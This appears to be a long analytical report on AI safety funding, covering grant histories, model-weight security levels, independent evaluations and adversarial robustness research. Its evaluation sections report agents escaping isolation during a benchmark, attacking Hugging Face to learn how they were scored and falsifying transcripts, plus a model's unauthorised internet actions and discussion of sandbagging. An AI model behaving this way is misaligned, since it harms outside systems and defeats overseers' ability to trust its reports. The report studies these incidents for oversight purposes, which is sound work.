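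In *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (2024), Goddard, Castle and colleagues modelled how many Americans would have died of five common cancers if nothing had improved since 1975. They then estimated how many deaths prevention, screening and treatment had each averted.

| Cancer | Deaths averted, 1975–2020 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
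| Lung | 3.45 million | Less smoking, 98% |
| Breast | 1.03 million | Treatment, about 75%; screening, 25% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | Screening, 79%; treatment, 21% |
| Prostate | 360,000 | Screening, 56%; treatment, 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | Screening, almost all |

Prevention and screening averted 4.75 million of these deaths, or 80%, and less smoking alone averted well over half. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, long before the Act. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023, mostly because of taxes, warnings, advertising bans and changing habits. The biggest gain against cancer thus came from adopting a known fix, and a larger research budget could have done little to speed that up. Siegel and colleagues estimate that smoking will still cause more than 180,000 cancer deaths in 2026.

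The 80% figure probably understates what treatment has done for cancer as a whole. The model leaves out leukaemia, lymphoma and melanoma, where much of the improvement came from better drugs, and the newest drugs had only a few years to affect its totals. Lung cancer deaths have fallen faster since 2013, by about 4% a year compared with 2% before. Better treatment is one reason, since 10% of patients whose lung cancer has spread to distant organs or tissues now survive five years, up from 2% in the mid-1990s.

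### What extra research money buys

National totals cannot show what an extra dollar achieves, because progress also attracts money. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, 2019) addresses this problem by using a feature of how the NIH awards grants. Committees score applications by scientific field, but separate institutes, each with its own budget and mostly devoted to particular diseases, decide which ones to fund. Two equally promising lines of research can therefore receive different amounts simply because one was competing for money from a larger budget. The paper compares such lines and traces the grants through scientific papers to the patents that cited those papers.

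An extra $10 million of NIH money led to about 2.7 additional patents by drug and biotechnology companies. About half of the patents concerned a different disease from the one the money was for, as happened on a larger scale with the virus programme and AIDS. The study is good evidence that biomedicine passes the output test, although a patent is far from being a cure and many patents are worth little. It measures only the effect of modest funding increases within an established review system, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of a sudden, large increase.

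Directing the money at a chosen subject is harder. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied which scientists applied to NIH competitions that reserved funds for particular topics. Getting scientists to change direction even slightly took substantial extra money, because those who change subject give up some of their expertise. The expense may still be worthwhile, as the competitions seem to have drawn more productive scientists than ordinary grants did. For a small field such as alignment, this suggests that attracting experienced outsiders will be expensive, and that a general increase in funding will mostly attract people with less expertise to give up.

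A short burst of funding is a poor way to build a field, even when each grant does some good, because new laboratories need money every year. Congress doubled NIH's budget from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, then let it stagnate, and by 2008 inflation had reduced its purchasing power by roughly a tenth. Meanwhile, universities had built laboratories and trained young scientists who needed grants of their own. The share of applications that won funding dropped from about 30% in 2003 to 20% in 2006.

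### Wentworth's median researcher

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has used cancer as a warning for alignment. In the discussion under Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), Wentworth said that alignment would be better off with no funding than with government funding. A commenter asked how the field could make less progress with $100 billion a year. The commenter argued that even a horribly inefficient system achieves more than a few uncorrupted hobbyists would, and that 300 perfectly coordinated people would have learned far less about cancer than the real field has.

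Wentworth replied that what a field counts as success depends on its median researcher, not its best ones. The best psychologists knew enough statistics to recognise bad studies, but the typical psychologist did not, so bad studies became famous and later failed to replicate. If politicians pour money into a field they do not understand, people with weak projects soon make up most of it. They then review the papers, award the grants and train the newcomers, and they have an incentive to defend standards their own work can meet. Good researchers may still get paid, but they have trouble finding one another.

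Wentworth thought cancer research survived this because clinical trials eventually show whether a treatment works. Alignment has no such ground truth, so Wentworth expected useful work to be less likely to survive. On this view, ten times the funding would produce far less than ten times the progress. Wentworth was unsure whether the money would help or harm alignment, but expected a clearly bad result overall because some of it would also speed up development of more powerful AI.

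As evidence, Wentworth pointed to the low success rate of cancer drugs in trials and suggested that a tenfold cut in funding might do patients little harm. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo, 2019) found that 3.4% of cancer drug programmes that began human trials ended in approval, compared with 13.8% for all diseases. But cancer may be harder to treat, and companies may reasonably test more drugs that are unlikely to work when a disease is fatal. The patent study also counts against so large a cut, since extra money was still producing results when NIH was already spending billions.

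The virus programme is better evidence for Wentworth. Its contractors reviewed one another's contracts, and its critics were afraid to give their names. The correction came from checking claims against ground truth, as Wentworth would predict, but it came well before any clinical trial, because a rival laboratory could test a supposed human virus and argue that it came from a mouse. Such laboratory checks are much quicker and cheaper than trials, and parts of alignment have similar checks. Another commenter made this point about interpretability and other experimental work, and added that machine learning still makes good progress despite being a huge field with a lot of public money.

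Wentworth answered that the dangerous problems are the ones without good feedback, because people can already see and fix the rest. A field that grows wherever results are easy to check could therefore become large and productive while neglecting the most important problems. This is a reason to be careful about which alignment research receives a sudden increase in funding, but a weak reason to prefer private donors to governments. As another commenter observed, private grantmakers in AI safety also tend to judge proposals by superficial signs and seldom examine the technical details.

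## What was spent on AI safety from 2015 to 2026, and what it produced

Private donors have paid for most AI safety research outside the AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Boston, ran the first competition for such grants in 2015, with $10 million that Elon Musk had promised and $1.2 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 300 researchers asked for $105 million in all, and 37 teams won $7.1 million.

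Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, soon became the field's largest funder. It mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The last three rows of the table come from its September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Year | Funder | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI | $7.1 million | Awards for up to three years; FLI's whole spending that year was $2.9 million |
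| 2017 | All funders | About $9 million | Rough estimate for the whole field |
| 2019 | Donors in the effective altruism movement | About $40 million | Rough estimate of their AI safety spending |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Over $70 million | AI safety grants |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | About $32 million | AI safety grants from February to August, some perhaps never paid |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $43 million | Technical grants, leaving out evaluations and benchmarks |
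| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168 million | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | The same, expected for the full year |

The totals depend heavily on what they include. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outsider's tally from October 2024, found $28 million in technical safety grants so far that year. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, a review by the foundation's chief executive (Berger, 2025), put technical research funding for the full year at roughly $50 million. The $168 million in the table also includes security and fieldbuilding (courses, mentoring and other ways to bring people into the field). But the last three rows use the same definition, under which commitments grew about sixfold in two years.

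Three grants make up nearly $300 million of the 2026 total. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, got $160 million. Redwood Research, which studies how to prevent harm from models that may be misaligned, got more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, got $68 million over three years, more than double what the same funder gave it in the previous four, and is roughly tripling its capacity. These are commitments, so part of the billion dollars will pay for work in 2027 and later. Coefficient Giving also encourages the organisations it funds to budget more for compute and salaries, so spending can grow much faster than the number of researchers.

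The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed that November, when the exchange went bankrupt. Some grantees never received the money they had been promised, and others were afraid to spend theirs in case the bankruptcy court ordered them to return it.

### Pledges and payments

In November, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) listed twelve funders besides Manifund, a platform that itself makes grants.

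| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the 2026 figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | An estimate for "AI resilience", which is wider than AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target from a deleted job advertisement, for money it directs on behalf of donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The most it plans to give to all its causes |
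| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million | A goal; it had raised over $60 million by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Grants from its main round, mostly for AI |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Expected first round, partly from donors to other funds listed here |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | A figure given privately to Manifund |
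| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | An estimate, as it has published no total |
| Four smaller funds | $7 million | $33 million | Mostly projections from part of the year or from longer pledges |

Including Coefficient Giving, the bulletin's figures total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums count some money twice, because funders give to one another. They leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and gifts such as the $7.5 million that OpenAI (the company, not the foundation) gave to a British government fund for independent alignment research.

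The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company, has promised far more than it has paid. In June 2026 it planned to invest over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, and was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. The AI resilience programme covers model safety, defences against biological and cyber attacks, and AI's effects on young people. By late September, according to a press report that Manifund cites, the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements for all purposes and paid out nearly $200 million. As of November it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants, so outsiders could not tell how much would go to alignment.

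The money from Anthropic is harder still to predict. The company's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and employees have promised shares. But the value of shares can change a lot before anyone sells them, and these donors may prefer other causes. Stan's figure of $40 billion a year was a projection, and donors have not yet given most of that money. Coefficient Giving says it is unclear how much new money will arrive or when, but it is helping organisations expand now because they need time to hire and plan. Some funders may also turn such money down. Astralis takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees, which keeps it independent of firms it may want to criticise.

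### A shortage that kept changing

Until 2023, grantmakers mostly told John Wentworth that they had more money than good projects. In summer 2023, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported that this had reversed within a month or two. Wentworth was relying mainly on casual conversations, but the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individuals and small projects, confirmed in the comments that it was short of money.

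One commenter blamed FTX, saying its easy money had encouraged people to enter the field and start projects, and that they all applied to the remaining funders when the money disappeared. Another had asked Open Philanthropy's staff, who said they had too few qualified grantmakers to give money away fast enough. But Open Philanthropy had also raised its standards after FTX collapsed, as a funder short of money would.

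These accounts can all be true because large and small applicants dealt with different funders. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. A small grant can take as much work to assess as a large one, so a well-known organisation might get $1 million more easily than an unknown researcher could get $10,000.

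By 2025 Berger thought that Open Philanthropy had expanded its technical safety funding too slowly. It had struggled to hire senior grantmakers and had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving said that its main limit was its own staff time and that promising projects outnumbered the people available to work on them. It began a search for founders of new organisations, offering them from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Small applicants still had difficulty getting funded. The programme grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million that year. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the money covered 33.

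Grantmakers' statements that they lack projects or money don't show whether the field has the ideas it needs. Grantmakers are comparing their budget with the number of applications they consider good enough, and they tend to relax or tighten that standard as the budget changes. In 2023 the stated shortage changed from projects to money because a donor had gone bankrupt and more people were applying, while alignment theory had changed little. Grantmakers can receive hundreds of fundable proposals to extend existing methods even if nobody knows how to supervise a system smarter than its overseers. Someone with the right idea may also write a poor application or not apply at all.

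### What came of the 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counted 43 published, peer-reviewed papers by recipients of its 2015 grants, and 87 workshops that they had organised or taken part in. The 43 publications listed in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* include several working papers and a technical report from 2013, two years before the grants began.

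Open Philanthropy reviewed the round after a year and a half. It thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway. The foundation had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements. It had also become more worried that some researchers were relabelling their existing plans as safety research. Many projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation would expect a single graduate student to cost.

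The review also gives rare evidence of what extra money bought. About eight of the 37 projects had fallen below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy added its contribution. Six of these went fairly well in their first year, and two made less progress than expected. This suggests the round could have spent a somewhat larger budget well, but the review relied on recipients' own reports, and Open Philanthropy was judging its own grant.

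At least one method from the round, influence functions, is still in use. Percy Liang of Stanford won $255,160 to study how to predict and prevent failures in AI systems. He and Pang Wei Koh then wrote *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which acknowledges an FLI award. An influence function estimates how much a training example affects a model's prediction, without retraining the model. If the example *z* gets slightly more weight, the model's parameters shift in proportion to −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*). The term ∇*L*(*z*) is the rate at which the error on that example changes with the parameters, and *H* measures how sharply the total error curves around the trained model.

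Koh and Liang tested this on hospital records by removing most of the children who had not been readmitted, so that a model wrongly learned to expect readmission for children. When they applied the method to a child whose case the model had got wrong, it ranked the four children left in the training data as the most influential records, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next. Statisticians had used influence functions since the 1970s, mostly on small data sets, so the grant helped to adapt an old idea to modern AI. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic applied the method to large language models.

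Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, won $50,000 to study how an AI system could do what a human overseer would want without asking each time. FLI also supported his work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out five problems that machine learning researchers could start running experiments on, including scalable oversight. FLI can't take much of the credit for the paper, because several of his co-authors worked at Google and he did part of his work on it for OpenAI. Stuart Russell's $342,727 grant at Berkeley led to a mathematical model of a machine that must learn a person's goal while helping to achieve it.

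Several people from the round have stayed in the field. Jan Leike, whose name is on one of the listed papers, now works on alignment at Anthropic. Liang advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety grants, and Andrew Critch, another listed author, is on the board of the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dario Amodei, who reviewed applications in 2015 as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, later co-founded Anthropic. Small grants helped some people keep going. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from another institute to pay for one part-time researcher for a little over a year. But many of these people were interested in AI safety before they applied and might have stayed without the money.

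### Benchmarks and visible results

A later round produced useful results much faster. In 2024 Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million on benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, for measuring what AI agents can do. By March 2025, Berger reported, the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them to test whether AI could help with cyberattacks or creating pandemics. Such tests become less useful as models improve. In 2025 Open Philanthropy still considered the existing benchmarks for dangerous abilities inadequate, and wanted harder ones that would stay useful for longer.

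*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that 68% of the $28 million in technical grants had gone to evaluations and benchmarks. It projected that all other technical grants would fall from $62 million in 2022 to $11 million in 2024. The analysis took a few hours and classified most grants by their names alone. Berger's figures for the whole year suggest that the share for evaluations and benchmarks was closer to half. The analysis also warned that better tests might show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them.

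Donors may prefer problems that money can visibly solve. A benchmark has a clear budget, a finished product and customers, while a theorist may have nothing to show after three years. Berger's account partly supports this, since the foundation had held back on technical research partly because earlier results were disappointing.

But the foundation also had a good reason to pay for benchmarks, because governments cannot respond sensibly to dangerous abilities that nobody can measure. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals, so one year's figures are weak evidence of a lasting preference. The next year, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* invited work in five areas, including model transparency and "trust from first principles", and the foundation set aside at least $40 million for this work. The 2026 grant to Resolution also funded alignment research.

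### Better measures than papers

The $7.1 million that FLI awarded in 2015 works out to about $165,000 for each of the 43 publications it counted, but this average is a very poor measure of what the grants produced. Most of the projects were still running when FLI made the count, and other funders had paid for some of the same work. The count also gives a paper that starts a new line of research the same weight as a short workshop paper, and it includes work that researchers would have done without the grants. AI systems now make papers easier to write, so publication counts can rise without any increase in knowledge.

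A better test is whether researchers who never received the money are using the method five or ten years later. Influence functions pass, but the test takes too long to guide next year's grants. Funders could learn sooner by comparing applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed them, which would also show how much of the work would have happened without the money. FLI turned down more than 250 applicants in 2015, enough for a rough comparison.

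Grantmakers can also test their own judgement. Berger says the foundation's grantmaking staff practise predicting the main outcomes of grants they approve, and then keep track of them. If they published those predictions with the results, outsiders could check whether grantmakers can tell good alignment work from bad, which Yudkowsky doubts.

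## Independent testing of models and the security of their weights

Testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights (the numbers a model learns) from theft are the two strongest candidates for AI safety problems limited by money. People already know a good deal about how to do both. About half of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks.

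### Five levels of security

A model's weights are what a developer gets for the money it spends on training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research institute RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights pays none of this, and running the model cost less than half a cent per 750 words. The developer can't monitor or block the thief's use of the model, or take the copy back.

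RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These include bribing staff, guessing passwords and plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Blocking one route leaves the others open, so RAND grouped the defences into five security levels (SLs), according to the attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
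|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; weights encrypted even in use; four layers |
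| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are so large. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the only link out of the building carries one megabyte a second, a thief needs 23 days to copy them, which gives guards time to notice.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and called for more research and development, especially on hardware that would let a model serve customers without exposing its weights. But it deliberately left out measures that required novel research or might not be feasible, so by its account the missing work was mostly development. Some of its experts thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, in which case no budget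 would be enough.

### What the companies have reached

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard of its own alongside Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Nineteen months later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both at or just below RAND's SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without seeing its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in its August risk report, Anthropic had described sophisticated insiders and states using novel attacks as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no leading developer could stop them.

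Much weaker attackers have also got in. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. Breaking into a company does not by itself give access to the weights.

The industry could afford the highest security level, SL5, though it would be expensive. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates in an undated essay that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that data centre companies are planning to invest hundreds of billions a year, and that security is simpler and cheaper to build in at the start. Philanthropists could pay for designs and prototypes but hardly for the buildings.

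RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could now use proven technology to build SL5 sites for running finished models, if users accept limited connections and software that rarely changes. Training and research are harder to protect because researchers constantly change code and move data. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would put this work on an isolated network. It would also require large transfers between the most secure sites to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

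The draft aims to let companies switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Work on chips has to start early because manufacturers need years to add security features. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. They also say that nobody can reliably detect hostile material that a sophisticated attacker has planted in training data, and that fully solving this problem will take breakthroughs.

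Even if a model's weights are well guarded, a rival can still steal research know-how. This know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation.

### Why companies spend less than they could

IFP gives two reasons why companies underinvest in security. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. That disadvantage is mostly lost speed. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

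According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now considers some of its earlier safety commitments sensible only if competitors match them. This position is convenient for a company that would rather not slow down, but it may also be true, and research grants would not change it.

Anthropic also seems limited by something other than money. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research by four and a half months to put the resources into many ordinary improvements due by July 2027. It doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years, when it thinks very powerful AI may arrive.

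### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation of a dangerous ability begins with a specific worry, for example that a model could break into a company's network without help. Evaluators write tasks that require the ability and choose a way to score the results, preferably automatically. They then try to get the model's best performance by giving it tools, varying the instructions and allowing many attempts. They often switch off its safeguards, because someone who stole the weights could remove them. An evaluation is independent if somebody other than the developer does this work and decides what to conclude.

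A model's test score means little without a comparison to people. In a human baseline, skilled people attempt the same tasks. In an uplift study, some people work with the model and others without it, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helps.

Human baselines cost more as models improve, because the tasks must get longer. Suppose three experts each attempt 100 tasks at $100 an hour. If each task takes a day, the baseline costs $240,000, and if each takes a working week, it costs $1.2 million. These figures are hypothetical, but real grants are of a similar size. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared just over $5 million, or roughly $450,000 each on average. Several were evaluations or uplift studies, including one at Morgan State University on how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI.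 The fund received more than 100 proposals, so at least it did not lack applicants.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An OpenAI evaluation went badly wrong in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

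OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work.

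Two of the causes were ordinary engineering faults. The agents shared a software service that did not keep its users apart, and some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. The agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar failure that summer, when Anthropic's models reached real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment run by another company. Money can fix such faults by paying for better isolation and for people to check the tasks. It is less clear what would fix the agents' willingness to join an attack that they recognised was outside their assignment.

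Independent scrutiny takes time and money. METR took no payment for this investigation, but three people spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

More money would have paid for more careful reading, but it would not have made the investigation independent of OpenAI. OpenAI agreed the scope with METR and could remove any non-public information, although METR says it marked every removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR also admits that in some editing decisions it considered whether companies would invite outsiders in again. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as American air-crash investigators, by law if necessary. METR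 has asked companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Evaluators want to know how a model will behave in use, but can only watch it during the test. If the model recognises the test, it may behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Test scenarios are often tidier than real work, which gives a capable model plenty of clues that it is being tested.

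The agents at OpenAI wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on such records. But the agents misbehaved during a test, so the incident is not evidence that models feign good behaviour when tested.

In August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its cybersecurity testing. According to Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions. A list of such actions does not show whether a model believed its targets were real or part of the exercise.

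Suppose a newer model attacks less often in the same test, but its outputs more often include the claim that it is being tested. It may behave better, detect tests better, or both. Running the test a thousand more times would measure the attack rate more precisely but would not separate these explanations. Money can pay for more realistic tests, though evaluators may struggle to fool a model with more knowledge than they have. Anthropic also plans to try its assessment methods on model organisms, but these contain only the flaws that researchers thought to plant.

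### Showing that an ability is absent

Repeated failures can't fully prove that a model lacks an ability, even though a single success proves that it has one. Suppose a model fails a task *n* times in a row and the attempts are independent. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is more than about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures, evaluators can be fairly confident that the success rate is below 0.3%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts could still expect up to 30 successes.

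More compute increases *n* and tightens the limit. But the calculation covers only the tasks, tools and instructions that the evaluators tried, and someone may find a better way to use the model a month after release. It also assumes that the model performed as well as it could during testing.

Developers are already having trouble measuring what their models can do. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its risk assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. Funders can pay for harder tests, which would help both companies for a while.

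### Security and testing under the five tests

Security does well on the plan test because specialists can list most of the measures and roughly estimate what the buildings would cost, although Thiergart and colleagues' draft still has open questions. Evaluators can also budget for tasks, baselines and compute, but not for a method that rules out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

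The benchmarks that Open Philanthropy funded in 2024 were in use within about a year. The evidence on what spending achieves in security is weaker, because companies do not publish their security spending alongside independent ratings of their security.

In both model testing and weight security, a successful attempt is stronger evidence than a failed one. A solved task proves that a model has an ability, and a successful break-in proves that a system is insecure. But a failed break-in may only mean that the testers were less skilled than a state's hackers, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain undetected for years.

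Neither independent testing nor weight security has a dependable curve for predicting progress. RAND's figures of two, four and eight layers of security come from expert judgement, and nobody has measured how much each layer lowers the risk of theft. Benchmark scores rise along curves, but the scores measure models' abilities, and they stop being informative when the best models solve nearly every task.

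The history of security suggests that progress comes more from planned work than from new ideas. Many of the SL5 measures adapt rules that governments developed over decades to protect secrets. Testing of AI agents is too new for its history to provide much evidence either way.

| Problem | What money can buy | What depends on access or political will | What needs new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | Most measures up to SL4; SL5 sites for running finished models | Slower research; government help with vetting; rules that bind rivals equally | Reliable detection of hostile training data |
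| Independent testing | Harder tasks, human baselines, compute, properly isolated test environments | Access to unreleased models and internal records; freedom to publish | Telling good behaviour from recognition of a test; strong evidence that an ability is absent |

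## A decade of research on robustness to hostile inputs

Progress on robustness to hostile inputs has been measured over time, unlike progress on independent testing and weight security, because researchers have spent years trying to raise the same public score. We can therefore compare how much work they did with how far the score moved.

In 2013 researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk by the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, the classifier is 99% confident that the picture shows guacamole. Researchers call an image altered this way an adversarial example.

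Carlini studies harmless failures, such as a classifier labeling an altered picture of a cat as guacamole, because deliberate attacks give a good estimate of the worst case. If somebody who is trying hard to make a model fail cannot do it, the model is unlikely to fail that way by chance.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The attacker has full access to the classifier and may change every pixel by up to 8/255 (about 3%) of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of the 10,000 test images that the classifier labels correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of attacks on every entry and records any lower score that later tests find. The undefended classifier on the leaderboard labels 94.78% of the unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

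Most of the best entries use adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed into a general method in 2017. At each step, the developer searches for the most damaging permitted change to a training image, then adjusts the model to label the altered image correctly. Formally, the developer seeks the parameters *θ* that minimise the average of max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), where *f* is the model with those parameters, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is a permitted change, *L* is the error, and the maximum is over all permitted changes. The search makes each step take about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

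| Year | Best robust accuracy | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | None |
| 2019 | 59.5% | Unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.9% | Photographs |
| 2021 | 66.6% | Photographs |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 50 million artificial images |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 300 million artificial images |

The score rose by almost 22 points in the first three years and by less than 8 in the next four. Carlini points out that the early trend, had it continued, would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the 2024 model first. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reported 76.63% that September without adversarial training, but its model is partly random and needs a different version of the test, so the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier scores.

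Making classifiers robust also lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones. The robust models were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended classifiers of the same or similar design. The best undefended classifier mislabels one unaltered image in 200, while the 2024 record holder mislabels about one in 16.

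### The price of a higher score

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who set the 2024 record, asked whether earlier teams had simply used too little compute. They trained classifiers of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on as many as 100 million artificial images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results from 233 combinations of model and data. For artificial images as good as real ones, their main formula reduces to

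*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

where *L* is the remaining error, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The other letters are constants that come from the fit. The first two terms shrink as a developer buys a larger model and more data, but *E* stays the same at any budget.

The formula implied that the previous record holders had trained too large a model on too little data. By correcting this, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the old score with 20% less training compute. When they used as much compute as the old record, roughly 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations by their own method of estimating it, they reached 71.59%. Their best model used more than 10²¹ operations and reached 73.71%, so about five times the compute, or somewhat more, raised the score by about two points.

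The curve eventually flattens near 90%, which is roughly how well people do. The paper estimates that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. At $2 an hour per chip, a program that sorts thumbnails into ten classes that robustly would cost around $1.3 trillion.

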